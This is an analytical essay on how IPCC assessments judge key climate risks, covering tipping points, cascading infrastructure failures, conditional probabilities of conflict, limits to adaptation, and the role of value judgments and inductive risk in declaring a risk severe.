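O'Neill and colleagues use *impact threshold* to mean a point beyond which the size of an impact, or the speed at which it grows, increases substantially. Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote of *tipping points* at which a community or ecosystem partly or fully collapses, and gave coastal communities that depend on fishing as an example. A village may cope when its catch falls by a tenth, or even a fifth. If the catch then falls so low that the only fish buyer closes, the remaining fishers have nowhere to sell their catch and the families leave.

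Thresholds matter for judging magnitude because past damage is a poor guide to the damage beyond them. Someone who had watched the village through its first two bad years would expect a third to be only a little worse. Economists face the same problem globally. O'Neill and colleagues note that every method of estimating economic losses at high levels of warming requires extrapolation and takes too little account of possible climate tipping points.

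Crossing a threshold is not always irreversible. *Climate change and critical infrastructure* (Karagiannis, Turksezer and colleagues, 2019), a study of floods and power grids for the European Commission, describes a substation in Queensland, Australia, that flooded in 2010. The water did not reach the critical equipment, and the surrounding area lost power for three hours at most. Slightly deeper water could have disabled the substation for much longer, but engineers could still have repaired it.

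Warm-water coral reefs may have both a threshold and an irreversible loss. In 2022, O'Neill and colleagues had high confidence that 1.5°C of warming would put these reefs at risk of widespread decline by 2050, as they lost their complex structure and their ability to build themselves up. The University of Exeter published the *Global Tipping Points Report* in October 2025, when warming was about 1.4°C. According to the National Oceanography Centre's summary (2025), the report found that reefs "are passing their thermal tipping point", which lies between 1°C and 1.5°C, with a central estimate of 1.2°C.

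McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), who worked on the reef chapter, explained what they meant in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*. They gave three reasons: warming, which they put at about 1.35°C, has passed the central estimate; 2024 alone was above 1.5°C, the top of the range; and they expect the long-term average to reach 1.5°C within a decade. They also pointed to the 2023–2025 bleaching event, in which more than 80% of the world's warm-water reefs experienced enough heat to cause bleaching. Bleaching is a stress response in which corals lose the algae that feed them.

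This is strong evidence of rapid decline, and somewhat weaker evidence that reefs have already crossed the threshold. Long-term warming of 1.35°C is above the middle of the estimated range but still inside it, so the true threshold could be a little higher. Bleached corals can also recover if the water cools soon enough, so exposure to bleaching-level heat doesn't always kill them. IFLScience's *Earth breaches its first climate tipping point* reports a finding that reefs have a more than 99% chance of passing the threshold even if warming stops at 1.5°C. This adds little evidence, because it follows almost directly from an estimated range that ends at 1.5°C.

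Whether the loss is irreversible is a separate question from whether reefs have crossed a threshold. The headline of Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025) implies that it is irreversible, but the text says reefs will be lost "unless global warming is reversed". McField and colleagues wrote, "We’re not saying everything is now lost." In their view, reefs will not keep working at any meaningful scale unless warming comes back below 1.2°C, and the outcome depends on how far and for how long temperatures stay too high. On their account, reefs may have crossed the threshold while some of the permanent damage is still avoidable, so treating the two as the same would mean giving up on reefs that people could still save.

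### How harm spreads

When a reef dies, waves reach the shore with more force, fishers lose their catch and hotels lose their guests. O'Neill and colleagues rate a risk higher if it could set off such a chain of *cascading effects*. Trade can spread the harm far away, as when a failed wheat harvest in one country raises the price of bread in another.

O'Neill and colleagues mapped such chains among their key risks. The IPCC notes that the arrows on the map come from qualitative judgment, not quantitative modelling. Figures have to come from single cases. For Europe, the chapter reports that when a flood causes a power cut, the indirect cost to the local economy is six to eight times the direct flood damage and the cost of repairs.

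That figure comes from a study by Karagiannis and colleagues, who made a different comparison. They modelled floods in "Hazardville", their name for a large western European city with about 1.28 million people and 41 substations. Before the water arrives, the grid operator switches off the substations in its path. This cuts power to customers well beyond the flooded streets, and the power stays off after the water has gone, until workers finish the repairs.

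To put a price on this, the researchers assumed that all business stops wherever there is no power:

Lost output = yearly output per person ÷ 365 × people affected × days.

The cost estimate for a flood with a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year is based on an assumed six days of flooding and ten days without power. The total is about €814 million. Lost output accounts for roughly €810 million, more than 99% of the total, and repairs to substations and power lines for less than €5 million.

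The figure of six to eight times compares the output lost to the flood and the power cut together with the output lost to the flood alone. To illustrate with invented populations, if 50,000 people live in the flooded streets, the city loses 300,000 person-days of work over six days of flooding. If 200,000 people, including those 50,000, lose power for ten days, the city loses 2 million person-days, almost seven times as many. The longer duration accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and the larger area, with four times as many people, accounts for the rest.

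The indirect losses were well over a hundred times the cost of repairing the grid. Their ratio to all direct flood damage is unknown because the researchers did not estimate damage to houses, shops or roads, so the study does not show that indirect losses were six to eight times the direct damage.

The six-to-eight figure is also uncertain. The model assumes that everyone gets electricity from the nearest substation and that the operator cannot reroute power from another one, although real grids often have such backups. It also assumes that no substation has a levee and that power returns everywhere at the same time. These assumptions tend to make the estimated loss larger. In the first edition of the study, Karagiannis, Turksezer and colleagues (2017) gave a figure of three to five times and attributed 95–98% of the total cost to repairs. The second edition almost completely reversed that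 division.

Applying the number to another city would be unwise, but the mechanism is well supported. O'Neill and colleagues report that infrastructure disruptions in low- and middle-income countries cost firms up to $300 billion a year and households up to $90 billion. Natural hazards cause 10% to 70% of these disruptions, depending on the sector and region. In a British study that the chapter cites, a small increase in minor road flooding caused a disproportionately large disruption of emergency services.

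Cascades also affect which infrastructure is worth protecting. Vanniya Perumal, in *Critical infrastructure failure escalates the macroeconomic impacts of disasters*, found that choosing assets by the maximum damage they could suffer may be ineffective, and that it is more efficient to protect those that serve crucial parts of the economy with few alternatives. A planner who sorts substations by repair cost might rank a small one near the bottom, even if the city's only hospital depends on it.

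## Likelihood, timing, vulnerability and the ability to respond

Magnitude describes how bad a harm would be if it happened. The IPCC also considers how likely the harm is, when it would come, and whether people or ecosystems could respond to it. Vulnerability is not a separate criterion on the 2022 list, but it affects the judgment under each of these criteria.

### The probability of severe consequences

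O'Neill and colleagues define likelihood as the probability of high-magnitude consequences, which can differ greatly from the probability of the hazard. A coastal town may be almost certain to face a violent storm within ten years, but if everyone can reach a shelter, mass deaths are improbable.

Many of these probabilities have no number. O'Neill and colleagues accept that authors may be unable to quantify a likelihood, and that any estimate may hold only under certain assumptions about hazard, exposure or vulnerability. For example, they wrote, without giving a number, that severe water scarcity has a "relatively high likelihood" around 2050, at about 2°C of warming, in northern Africa, northern China, southern Australia and several other dry regions.

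Likelihood also differs from confidence. In the Fourth Assessment, the IPCC explained the difference using surveys in which experts estimate a probability. The central estimate expresses the likelihood, and the spread mainly reflects the confidence. Suppose one panel's estimates of the chance that a dam will fail range from 24% to 28%, and another's from 5% to 60%. Both may centre on 26%, but an engineer has much better grounds for relying on the first.

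### An estimate for armed conflict

For armed conflict, O'Neill and colleagues did have a numerical estimate, which came from interviews with scholars. Researchers had disagreed for a decade about how far climate contributes to conflict, so Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019), in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, interviewed eleven leading scholars with differing views, selected from about 65 candidates. The study covered organised armed conflict within countries. Each scholar was interviewed for six to eight hours, joined a two-day group discussion and could then revise their estimates.

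The experts considered one world about 2°C warmer than before industrialisation and another about 4°C warmer. For each, they estimated the probability that climate change would alter the risk of conflict negligibly, moderately or substantially. "Substantially" meant severe and widespread effects, a standard based on the IPCC's criteria for key risks. On average, they put the probability of a substantial increase at 13% for 2°C and 26% for 4°C. Individual estimates for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%.

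The 26% is the chance that warming would make armed conflict substantially more frequent, longer or more destructive, not the chance of a war. The experts also judged that climate had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts so far. That figure is a share of past conflicts, while the other two are probabilities about a future world compared with today's climate, so the three do not form a trend.

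Both future estimates assume that population, economic development and government capacity stay at today's levels. This assumption matters because the experts considered climate a minor cause of past conflicts and ranked low development, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence as the most influential causes. If states became stronger or weaker, the 26% estimate could change substantially.

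The geographer Mike Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, objected that the study doesn't make clear whether it attributes conflict to climate or to climate change. This is a serious problem for the 5% figure, which includes the effects of droughts and El Niño years that would have happened anyway. It is less serious for the 13% and 26% figures, because they came from questions about additional warming.

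O'Neill and colleagues judged that the effects described to the experts would exceed their own threshold for severity, which is based on battle deaths. They concluded, with low confidence, that 4°C of warming would produce severe risks to peace in present-day societies. But the chapter and the elicitation are not independent evidence, because two of the eleven experts, Halvard Buhaug and Cullen Hendrix, helped write the chapter, as did Katharine Mach, who conducted the interviews.

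### From a conditional to an overall probability

A 26% chance of severe effects at 4°C is a *conditional* probability, since it applies only if the world warms that much. The overall probability also depends on how likely 4°C is. If the world could only warm by 2°C or by 4°C, the calculation would be

P(severe) = P(severe at 4°C) × P(4°C) + P(severe at 2°C) × P(2°C).

The table uses the experts' 26% and 13% with three invented values for the chance of reaching 4°C.

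| Assumed chance of 4°C | 4°C and severe effects | 2°C and severe effects | Overall chance of severe effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 11.7% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 7.8% | 9.1% | 16.9% |
| 50% | 13.0% | 6.5% | 19.5% |

In the first row, taking 26% as the overall probability would overstate it by almost a factor of two. Looking only at the 4°C world would miss more than four-fifths of the overall probability, which comes from the 2°C world. That world is less dangerous but much more likely.

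A full calculation would also need probabilities for different future societies, since the experts assumed present-day societies. O'Neill and colleagues think overall risks to peace may decline despite warming if the other causes of conflict weaken enough.

A conditional finding can still hold when estimates of future warming change. In 2026, van Vuuren and colleagues judged that the emissions behind RCP8.5 had become implausible. This gave readers a reason to lower their estimate of the chance of 4°C, but it did not change the 26%, which assumes that level of warming. An overall probability would also require the IPCC to predict what governments, its own readers, will do, because warming depends on their decisions.

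### Early, fast and persistent risks

O'Neill and colleagues rate a risk higher if it arrives sooner or grows faster, because people and ecosystems then have less time to adapt. Similarly, the Fourth Assessment treats a sudden harm as more significant than the same harm spread over many years, because nobody has had the chance to prepare.

Whether a risk is arriving too soon depends on how long the response takes. A city that needs 20 years to plan and build a reservoir can put off the decision if a water shortage is 40 years away, but if the shortage is 10 years away, the city will be short of water for a decade even if it starts today. O'Neill and colleagues applied this reasoning to water scarcity. Dams and large water transfers can take decades to build, and rainfall forecasts for many regions are so uncertain that governments may not know in time which ones they need.

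Timing can also matter because of what else is happening. For floods and droughts, O'Neill and colleagues considered whether an event might coincide with another stress, such as a pandemic arriving after a storm has damaged local infrastructure.

A *persistent* risk lasts because the hazard, the exposure and the vulnerability behind it last. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with a temporary risk, such as one that arises while a war or an economic downturn leaves people unusually vulnerable. Persistence matters most when disasters return before people have recovered. Some economists have found that economies recover from climate-related disasters within two years on average, while others have found that the effects of cyclones last 15 to 20 years. If a severe cyclone strikes an island every ten years, the first finding implies that the island has eight normal years out of ten, and the second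 implies that it never fully recovers.

### Harm that emission cuts come too late to prevent

Oppenheimer and colleagues gave a further reason to worry about risks in the next few decades. They consider a risk more threatening when nobody can effectively change the hazard's likelihood than when cutting emissions can reduce it. Risks that will already be large in the next few decades under a range of emissions scenarios are much harder to reduce by cutting emissions than those that become large late in the century.

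This follows from how slowly the climate responds. In their 2016 article on the Fifth Assessment, Mach and colleagues called the next few decades an era of committed climate change, because projected warming is similar whether emissions fall steeply or stay high. They called the second half of the century an "era of climate options", when projected warming differs between those scenarios.

In the near term, most of the protection has to come from adaptation. According to the Fifth Assessment's ratings, a high level of adaptation could keep the average key risk from rising until 2030–2040, but not later in the century, even if warming reaches only 2°C.

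The delay differs between hazards. Of the impacts that Oppenheimer and colleagues assessed, emission cuts would bring benefits soonest for ocean surface acidity and latest for sea level rise. Slower warming also gives people more time, possibly several decades, to adapt to any given temperature. For example, a port that will face a metre of sea level rise regardless could still gain time to move its warehouses.

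### Whether this discounts future people

These rules seem unfair to people not yet born. If a distant harm counts for less than a near one, a death in 2085 appears to matter less than one in 2035.

The Fifth and Sixth Assessments both give a reason that avoids that conclusion. Two towns might each face a flood that would kill 1,000 people if nobody prepared, one in 2035 and the other in 2085. If a sea wall takes 30 years to build, only the second town can have one in time. The earlier flood is then the greater risk, even if every life counts equally, because more people will probably die in it.

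The argument works only if the second town can use the extra fifty years to protect itself. If no wall or other measure could protect either town, the later date is no reason to rank the second flood lower. The town also has to act in that time, and O’Neill and colleagues found "negligible evidence that existing responses are adequate to reduce climate risk".

Economists' *discounting*, by contrast, converts future losses into a smaller present value. The Fourth Assessment acknowledged that the choice of rate can influence whether a decision-maker calls a distant harm key. At 3% a year, a loss of $1 trillion in 200 years has a present value of about $2.7 billion. At 1% it is about $137 billion, fifty times as much. One possible defence of a positive rate is that later generations will be richer. A rate that shrinks their losses merely because they live later is open to the objection, and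 the argument from adaptation time doesn't depend on such a rate.

A weakness in the Fifth Assessment's argument about emissions is that a risk that emission cuts could prevent is less threatening only if somebody makes the cuts. A government's decision about how far to cut can affect late-century risks the most, so treating their lower rating as a reason for delay would be a mistake.

The objection applies most strongly to the time horizon. O'Neill and colleagues considered dangerous interference over the course of the 21st century, which leaves out people harmed in 2150. The Fourth Assessment had made an exception for distant impacts that nearer events set in motion. Its example was the West Antarctic ice sheet, where ice shelves melting over 100 to 200 years might lead to irreversible ice loss and a large rise in sea level over a much longer period.

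The 2022 criteria account for such large changes through irreversibility, which is part of the magnitude criterion. If the loss of an ice sheet becomes irreversible in 2080, that loss can weigh in a judgment about this century even though most of the water arrives later. Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote that sustained warming above some threshold would melt nearly all of Greenland's ice over a millennium or more and raise the sea by up to 7 metres.

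Emissions in this century will contribute to deaths in the heatwaves of 2150. A horizon of 2100 still excludes those deaths, because the harm neither begins in this century nor involves the collapse of a large system.

### How vulnerability affects a judgment

The Fifth Assessment had five separate criteria for vulnerability, the propensity to suffer harm. In the Sixth, authors consider vulnerability when they estimate how large and how likely the consequences are, how long the risk will last and how well people could respond. O’Neill and colleagues had high confidence that every potentially severe risk to a particular region, sector or group requires high exposure or vulnerability, low adaptation, or both. Such a risk does not necessarily require high warming.

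The best-known evidence for the effect of vulnerability is the Sixth Assessment's finding that floods, droughts and storms killed people at 15 times the rate in highly vulnerable regions as in regions of very low vulnerability. Differences in the hazards each region faced may account for part of the gap, but it is still large enough to matter when authors judge the effect of warming.

Suppose two regions have equal populations and the same storms, but one has 15 times as many storm deaths. Warming then raises storm deaths by 20% in each.

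| | Very low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year without warming | 10 | 150 |
| Deaths a year with warming | 12 | 180 |
| Deaths added by warming | 2 | 30 |

The same change in climate causes 15 times as many extra deaths in the vulnerable region. An author can therefore leave out the 150 deaths that would have happened anyway and still find that vulnerability makes the climate risk much larger.

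The two assessments treated those 150 deaths differently. According to Mach and colleagues' 2016 article, the risk levels in the Fifth Assessment covered the total risk from climatic and other causes, which here is 180 deaths against 12. The guidance for the Sixth, given by O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues in *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions Supplementary Material*, was to assess only the change due to climate change, which is 30 deaths against 2. The ratio is the same either way in this example, but it would differ if warming had little effect on storms in the vulnerable region, because the total risk there would stay high while the added risk fell almost to zero.

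Vulnerability is hard to project because it can change faster than the climate. Where research on the future was lacking, O'Neill and colleagues let authors combine present vulnerability and exposure with the worse hazards they expected. This keeps the judgment close to what has been observed, but it will overstate the risk in a country that is building good hospitals and understate it in one whose population is moving to the coast.

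### Soft and hard limits to adaptation

A risk is more severe if people or ecosystems have little ability to respond to it. A measure that works in theory may still be unavailable in practice. The Fourth Assessment calls for considering whether people have the money, knowledge and incentive to carry it out, whether it would come in time and whether it fits their culture.

Adaptation reaches a *limit* when it can no longer protect what people value from intolerable risk. A limit is *soft* if options exist or may appear later but are currently unavailable, usually because they cost too much or institutions fail to deliver them. A limit is *hard* if no further action is possible.

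In Bangladesh, richer farming households respond to riverbank erosion by changing crops and planting times. Poorer households, with little access to credit, turn to kitchen gardens and livestock, which don't bring in enough to live on. Many then look for other work or leave. The poorer farmers are approaching a soft limit to adaptation, not a hard one, since a loan might give them the same options as their neighbours.

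On Boigu Island in Australia, a soft limit to adaptation may become a hard one. The sea wall and drains no longer keep out the highest tides. Residents have raised their houses, but salt water still stands on the ground after floods. They have little high land to move to and too little money for better defences. Funding could overcome this soft limit, perhaps for decades. If the sea keeps rising and nobody builds better defences, the island could become uninhabitable, a hard limit to staying there.

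It would not necessarily be a hard limit to earning a living, because the islanders could do that elsewhere. Limits therefore depend on what people are trying to protect. An official who cares only about incomes might see relocation as successful adaptation, but many residents are strongly attached to the place and would see relocation as the loss they had been trying to prevent.

O’Neill and colleagues link some limits to dates or temperatures:

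- On small islands, drought, lower rainfall and rising seas could push freshwater supplies past recovery by 2060 under RCP4.5, a medium scenario, or by 2040 under RCP8.5. The date is 2030 if ice sheets also collapse.
- Restoring and managing coral reefs stops being effective after 2°C of warming (high confidence), and shading them after 3°C (medium confidence).
- In Europe, people and health systems can no longer adapt to the heat above 3°C (high confidence). Annual heat deaths would rise from 30,000 at 1.5°C to as many as 90,000 at 3°C in 2100.

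All three are hard limits, although Europe also faces soft limits in cooling its buildings. Islanders reach their limit twenty years later under the lower-emissions scenario, so cutting emissions can help even when it cannot remove a limit. The 2030 date assumes both the highest emissions and a collapse of ice sheets, so it is a poor guide to what islanders should expect.

The boundary between soft and hard limits is not always clear. O'Neill and colleagues list the water shortage that would restrict irrigation on European farms above 3°C as a soft limit. They list the shortage that southern European communities would face at 3°C as a hard limit. This may be because farmers can switch to crops that need less water, while a town has no substitute for water.

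There is also little evidence for exact limits to adaptation. O'Neill and colleagues drew on 1,682 publications about how people had adapted, but most of the evidence concerned obstacles that might lead to a limit. Few studies specified the level of warming at which adaptation would fail.

Greater warming can reduce the ability to respond to social risks too. The experts Mach and colleagues interviewed about conflict estimated the chance that substantial investment could reduce climate-related conflict risk at 67% for conflicts so far and 57% for a world 4°C warmer.

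### Whether weak government should make a climate risk key

O'Neill and colleagues found that money, governance, institutions and policy are the main causes of soft limits. Oppenheimer and colleagues had high confidence that risk will increase in countries with severe governance failure unless governance improves, because climate change will interact with greater human vulnerability. By these criteria, a flood risk can be key in a badly governed country even if the same flood would be only a nuisance elsewhere.

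Some readers may object that such a risk is a failure of government. A climate treaty cannot stop corruption or train nurses, and a list of key climate risks could fill up with harms that have little to do with the climate. If listing a risk also brought money, a government might gain by neglecting its flood defences.

The guidance for the Sixth Assessment deals with part of this objection. Authors should count only the risk that climate change adds, but O'Neill and colleagues wrote that its dependence on other conditions "can and should be taken into account". Suppose poor government explains the whole difference in vulnerability between the two regions in the example. The climate risk then includes the 30 deaths that warming adds, but not the 150 that would occur without it. Warming would have added only 2 deaths under better government, so the other 28 depend on both warming and poor government.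 Excluding those 28 because a minister failed to build shelters would give less weight to the people who died, although few of them had any control over the minister.

Climate also affects government capacity, and may reduce a country's ability to respond when it most needs it. O'Neill and colleagues report that greater climate vulnerability has raised countries' borrowing costs, and that disasters and higher temperatures can slow the growth that pays for public services.

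Weak government should therefore be able to make a climate risk key if warming adds substantially to the harm and the weakness is likely to last. Decades of state failure are a good reason to call a risk in 2070 key, but a coup that closes ministries for six months is not.

Calling the risk key leaves open how to respond to it. Preventing the warming would save 30 lives a year in the vulnerable region. Bringing its shelters, warnings and hospitals up to the standard of the other region would save 168 a year, even if the warming still happened.

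## Importance, and where value judgments enter

Authors can use evidence to argue about how large, likely or near a harm is. *Importance*, how much the affected system matters to people, is harder to argue about with evidence. Two people could agree on every fact about a reef and still disagree about how bad its loss would be. IPCC authors acknowledged this in 2007, 2014 and 2022, but handled it differently each time.

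### From a listed criterion to an empty row

In 2007, the IPCC separated largely factual criteria from normative ones. The normative criteria were importance, fairness, the prospects for adaptation, the uniqueness of the threatened system and people's aversion to risk. The IPCC considered confidence partly factual and partly subjective.

Adaptation is among the normative considerations because judging whether people can adapt can involve assumptions about what they are willing to give up. Engineers can test whether a sea wall will hold, but a planner who assumes that islanders could simply move inland is also making a value judgment on their behalf.

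The IPCC called importance "salient, though subjective" and gave two kinds of reason for considering something important. An ecosystem may matter because it is the only home of many species or because people depend on it. For example, a mountain snowpack that supplies meltwater to many people may seem more important than an equally large one with few people downstream. These reasons can conflict. If the second snowpack feeds the only stream where a certain fish lives, a biologist and a water engineer might rank the two in opposite orders even if both have the facts right.

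In the Fifth Assessment, Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote that key risks "embody a normative component" because societies may rank types of loss differently. But they argued that judging importance is "less subjective" when the survival of a society, community or ecosystem is at stake. This is reasonable for a loss such as a village's only well, but most losses fall short of destroying a community, and people can disagree about what survival means. If every resident of an island moves safely abroad, for example, the community may not have survived even though all its members have.

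For the Sixth Assessment, O'Neill and colleagues declined to judge importance themselves, because the values that determine it vary between people and cultures and over time. For example, some people badly want to preserve an archaeological site that others do not care about, and a commuter railway that is essential to one household may be useless to another.

O'Neill and colleagues' guidance to the teams that assessed the eight groups of key risks is less clear about who judges importance. It lists five criteria for defining "severe", with importance first. But in the template where teams marked the criteria that applied to each risk, the row for importance has the note "No need to mark this one". This could mean that importance was for readers to judge, as the chapter implies. It could also mean that somebody had already judged each risk important, because a risk had to be important to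 be assessed at all.

The chapter's definitions favour the second reading. O'Neill and colleagues define importance as the degree to which a risk is relevant to interpreting dangerous interference, and they call a risk key because of that same relevance. Calling a risk key therefore means judging it important, so authors who publish a list of key risks cannot leave importance entirely to their readers.

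### Why facts alone do not produce a list

The concessions in the three assessments amount to a short argument:

1. A risk is severe only if it threatens something that matters.
2. People differ about what matters, and facts about the climate and its effects do not settle the question.
3. Therefore no list of severe risks follows from facts alone.

The first premise is close to the IPCC's definition of risk, which Oppenheimer and colleagues limit to situations "where something of value is at stake". Under this definition, even an enormous rockfall on Mars is not a risk, because it threatens nothing of value to anyone.

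The second premise requires more than disagreement. Glaciologists disagree about how fast an ice sheet will melt, but better measurements may settle that. No measurement of the climate could settle whether a historic church deserves more protection than a railway that would cost the same to save. Some philosophers believe such questions have correct answers, but even if they are right, the answers would have to come from moral reasoning, so the conclusion still holds.

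The argument shows that a list depends on values, but not that it would change much if the values did. People with very different values may produce much the same list, since a flood that would submerge a capital city is severe whether they care about lives, money or culture. And a list based on misread data is wrong whatever values went into it.

### Judging everything except importance

An imaginary coastal district of a million people can serve to test the Sixth Assessment's solution. Warming would bring the district three losses.

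| Risk | Deaths | Damage | People who lose their homes for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding of the port | 0 | $900 million | 0 |
| Heatwaves in the city | 300 | $40 million | 0 |
| Loss of a fishing village and its ancestral graves | 0 | $2 million | 400 |

A team of authors that judges only magnitude, not importance, still has to choose a metric. The port ranks first if the team counts money, the heatwaves if it counts deaths, and the village if it counts lost homes.

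The team also has to judge how large the losses are by comparing them with something else. The worst storm in the district's history killed 500 people and did $600 million of damage. The port flood is severe by that standard, but the heatwaves are not. If the team compares the heatwaves with an ordinary bad summer, in which 50 people die, they look severe as well.

The scale of the assessment also matters. The village has 0.04% of the district's people, so its loss barely affects a judgment about the district but is total in a judgment about the village.

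The team has already ranked the three losses by choosing a metric, a comparison and a scale, even though it has written nothing about importance. The main objection to the Sixth Assessment's solution is that its teams made such choices for each group of risks, and the cut-offs they set reflect value judgments.

The criteria are still useful, though they don't make an author neutral. An author who finds old graves uninteresting can't leave out the village for that reason, and has to show that its loss would be small, unlikely, far in the future or easy to cope with.

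### Severe for whom, and in whose judgment

The instruction to specify "severe risks to whom" answers part of the objection. In the imaginary district, the team could write that losing the village is severe for the villagers and minor for the district's economy. Both statements are true, and separating them removes much of the apparent disagreement about the village.

Some disagreement remains, because if the district can afford to protect only one of the village and the port, its council has to compare losses that fall on different people. The instruction also needs a minimum number of people for whom a risk must be severe before it is listed. Almost every flood is severe for some household, so without a minimum the list would include almost every flood. Choosing that number is another value judgment.

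The guidance did not explain which "westernised value judgements" teams should avoid. The $2 million in the table is a plausible example if the villagers have never bought or sold their land and do not think of it as having a price. Assumptions can also distort which countries an assessment covers. About half of the early drafts in May 2020 described severe outcomes in developing countries and none in developed ones, and the guidance asked the teams to consider both.

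It also matters who made the judgments. The supplementary material names 45 members of the eight teams, 13 of whom are listed with a country in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean or Asia outside Japan. The evidence was limited too, because the review of how people have adapted to climate change covered only scientific publications. The researchers considered Indigenous and local knowledge relevant and at first tried to include it, but found no workable way to do so in the time they had. They searched in English, but accepted papers in other languages if the databases had indexed them in English.

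None of this shows that the judgments were westernised, because an author's country is a poor guide to their values. But people whose values differ from a team's are more likely than the team to notice its assumptions, however clearly the guidance warns against them.

### Whether readers can put in their own values

A good reply to the objection is that authors cannot avoid these choices but can disclose them. O'Neill and colleagues describe their definitions of severity as transparent but "nonetheless based on the respective author team's judgement", and treat their conclusions as conditional on those definitions. A finding then has the form "if *severe* means this, the risk becomes severe under these conditions". Readers who reject the definition can still accept the facts and apply their own definition.

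This works if readers have the figures they need. If the team in the coastal district publishes the whole table, a reader who cares most about lost homes can quickly redo the ranking. If it publishes only the damage in dollars and its verdict that the port flood is severe, that reader can see that the team counted money but can't redo the ranking by homes lost. The guidance required teams to name a metric for every criterion they used, but not to report the results under rival metrics.

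Readers also cannot re-rank a risk that is missing from the list. And people can easily drop a condition when they quote a finding. A minister who hears that a risk is "severe, with high confidence" may well not realize that the confidence depends on the team's chosen definition of "severe".

### How much evidence is enough

Values can also affect how much evidence an author demands before making a claim. Philosophers of science have debated this problem, which they call *inductive risk*, since the 1950s.

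Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner considered the usual arguments for values in science too weak. They rely on people's decisions about whether to do science at all and which problems to study, and a critic can reply that those decisions come before the scientific work begins.

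Authors who draw up a list of key risks can make two kinds of mistake. They may leave out a risk that becomes severe, so that nobody prepares for it, or they may list one that never does, so that governments waste money on it. Suppose that missing a severe risk is *M* times as bad as raising a false alarm, and that a risk has probability *p* of becoming severe. Listing it is the better choice if

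*p* × *M* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently *p* > 1 / (1 + *M*).

If a false alarm is as bad as missing a severe risk, the authors should list only risks with a probability above 50%. If missing a severe risk is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. Mach and colleagues' experts gave an average probability of 26% that the risk of armed conflict would be substantially higher at 4°C of warming. Two authors could accept that estimate and still disagree about whether to list the risk, because one is more worried about false alarms.

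Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, developed a moral version of the argument. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) reconstructs it as follows. Scientists' findings carry authority and so have consequences, especially when they are wrong. Scientists should therefore consider those consequences, as anyone should whose choices affect others. One of Douglas's examples is whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Regulators may shut down useful businesses if scientists wrongly conclude that dioxins do, while the public remains exposed if scientists wrongly conclude that they don't.

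### Reporting the uncertainty and leaving the decision to others

One reply is that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can report the probability and let governments decide what to do about it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended a view of this kind in 1956. For the conflict estimate, the experts would report only the 26% probability. A government would act on it if it considered a missed war nine times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it considered the two equally bad.

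Rudner anticipated this reply. He would say that anyone who reports a probability of 26% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 26%, and that the evidence for that hypothesis also has to be strong enough. Individual experts' estimates ranged from 10% to 50%, so anyone who reports only the average has decided that the spread can be left out. Douglas later argued similarly that scientists have to decide whether an estimate of uncertainty is itself accurate enough.

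Betz thinks scientists can escape this regress by weakening their claims until no practical doubt remains. They can give a range instead of a number, call an outcome possible instead of likely, or make a result conditional on an assumption. The statement that the experts' estimates ranged from 10% to 50% is about as certain as the statement that coal burns. Governments rely on statements this certain without asking what would happen if they were false, so scientists don't have to weigh the consequences of a mistake.

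His main example is the IPCC. Its uncertainty guidance for the Fifth Assessment distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a process that scientists hardly understand to a variable with a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each. If the evidence is poor, authors should say so and not guess at a number.

This is sound advice about likelihood, but weakening a claim makes it less useful as well as less likely to be wrong. The claim that warming may or may not lead to more wars could hardly be wrong, but it would help no one. How far to weaken a claim depends on whether it is worse to mislead governments or to leave them uninformed, which is again a question about values.

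The IPCC's confidence scale also limits hedging, because an author whose evidence falls between "medium" and "high" has to round up or down. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele generalised Rudner's assumption about the form in which scientists have to communicate their results, and concluded that advisers must make value judgments "for deep-seated pragmatic reasons".

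*Making Uncertainties Explicit*, a chapter on Jeffrey's ideal, argues that the ideal is achievable where the choice of methods adds little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the reported uncertainties. But it considers climate science a poor setting for the ideal.

Many IPCC scientists nevertheless aim for neutrality. Gundersen interviewed climate scientists who had written for the IPCC for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?* and found that they treat value-free science as a guiding ideal, both when they inform policymakers and when they speak in public. Betz also defends value-free science as an ideal to work toward, but admits that scientists may lack the time or resources to make every uncertainty explicit.

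Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, argues for minimising the influence of outside values when scientists accept or reject claims, without trying to exclude it altogether. He thinks critics of the ideal of value-free science have not adequately answered the original reasons for it, which were to protect the truth of scientific findings, the autonomy of the people who use them, and public trust.

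This seems the right standard for likelihood. An author who dreads war should not raise an estimate from 26% to 40% to get governments' attention. Rounding may be unavoidable, but the author can publish the unrounded estimates.

### Claims that mix fact and value

Better evidence would reduce the problem that Rudner described. With perfect knowledge of the coastal district, the team would not need to worry about mistakes in the number of deaths or the cost of the damage, but it would still have to decide which of the three losses was severe.

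Betz acknowledges that his defence does not address a related objection about *thick concepts*, which both describe something and evaluate it. "Cruel" is a standard example, and "severe" works in much the same way. Saying that a flood would be severe both describes its effects and judges them to be very bad.

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls an empirical generalisation a *mixed claim* if it concerns something whose definition relies on a normative standard, such as well-being, health or freedom. To find out whether unemployment reduces well-being, for example, researchers need data on unemployed people and a view of what it is for a life to go well. "Warming of 3°C would make water scarcity severe" is also a mixed claim. In LSE's *Value-Added Science*, Alexandrova explains that earlier work on values in science, including work on inductive risk, did not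 fit mixed claims.

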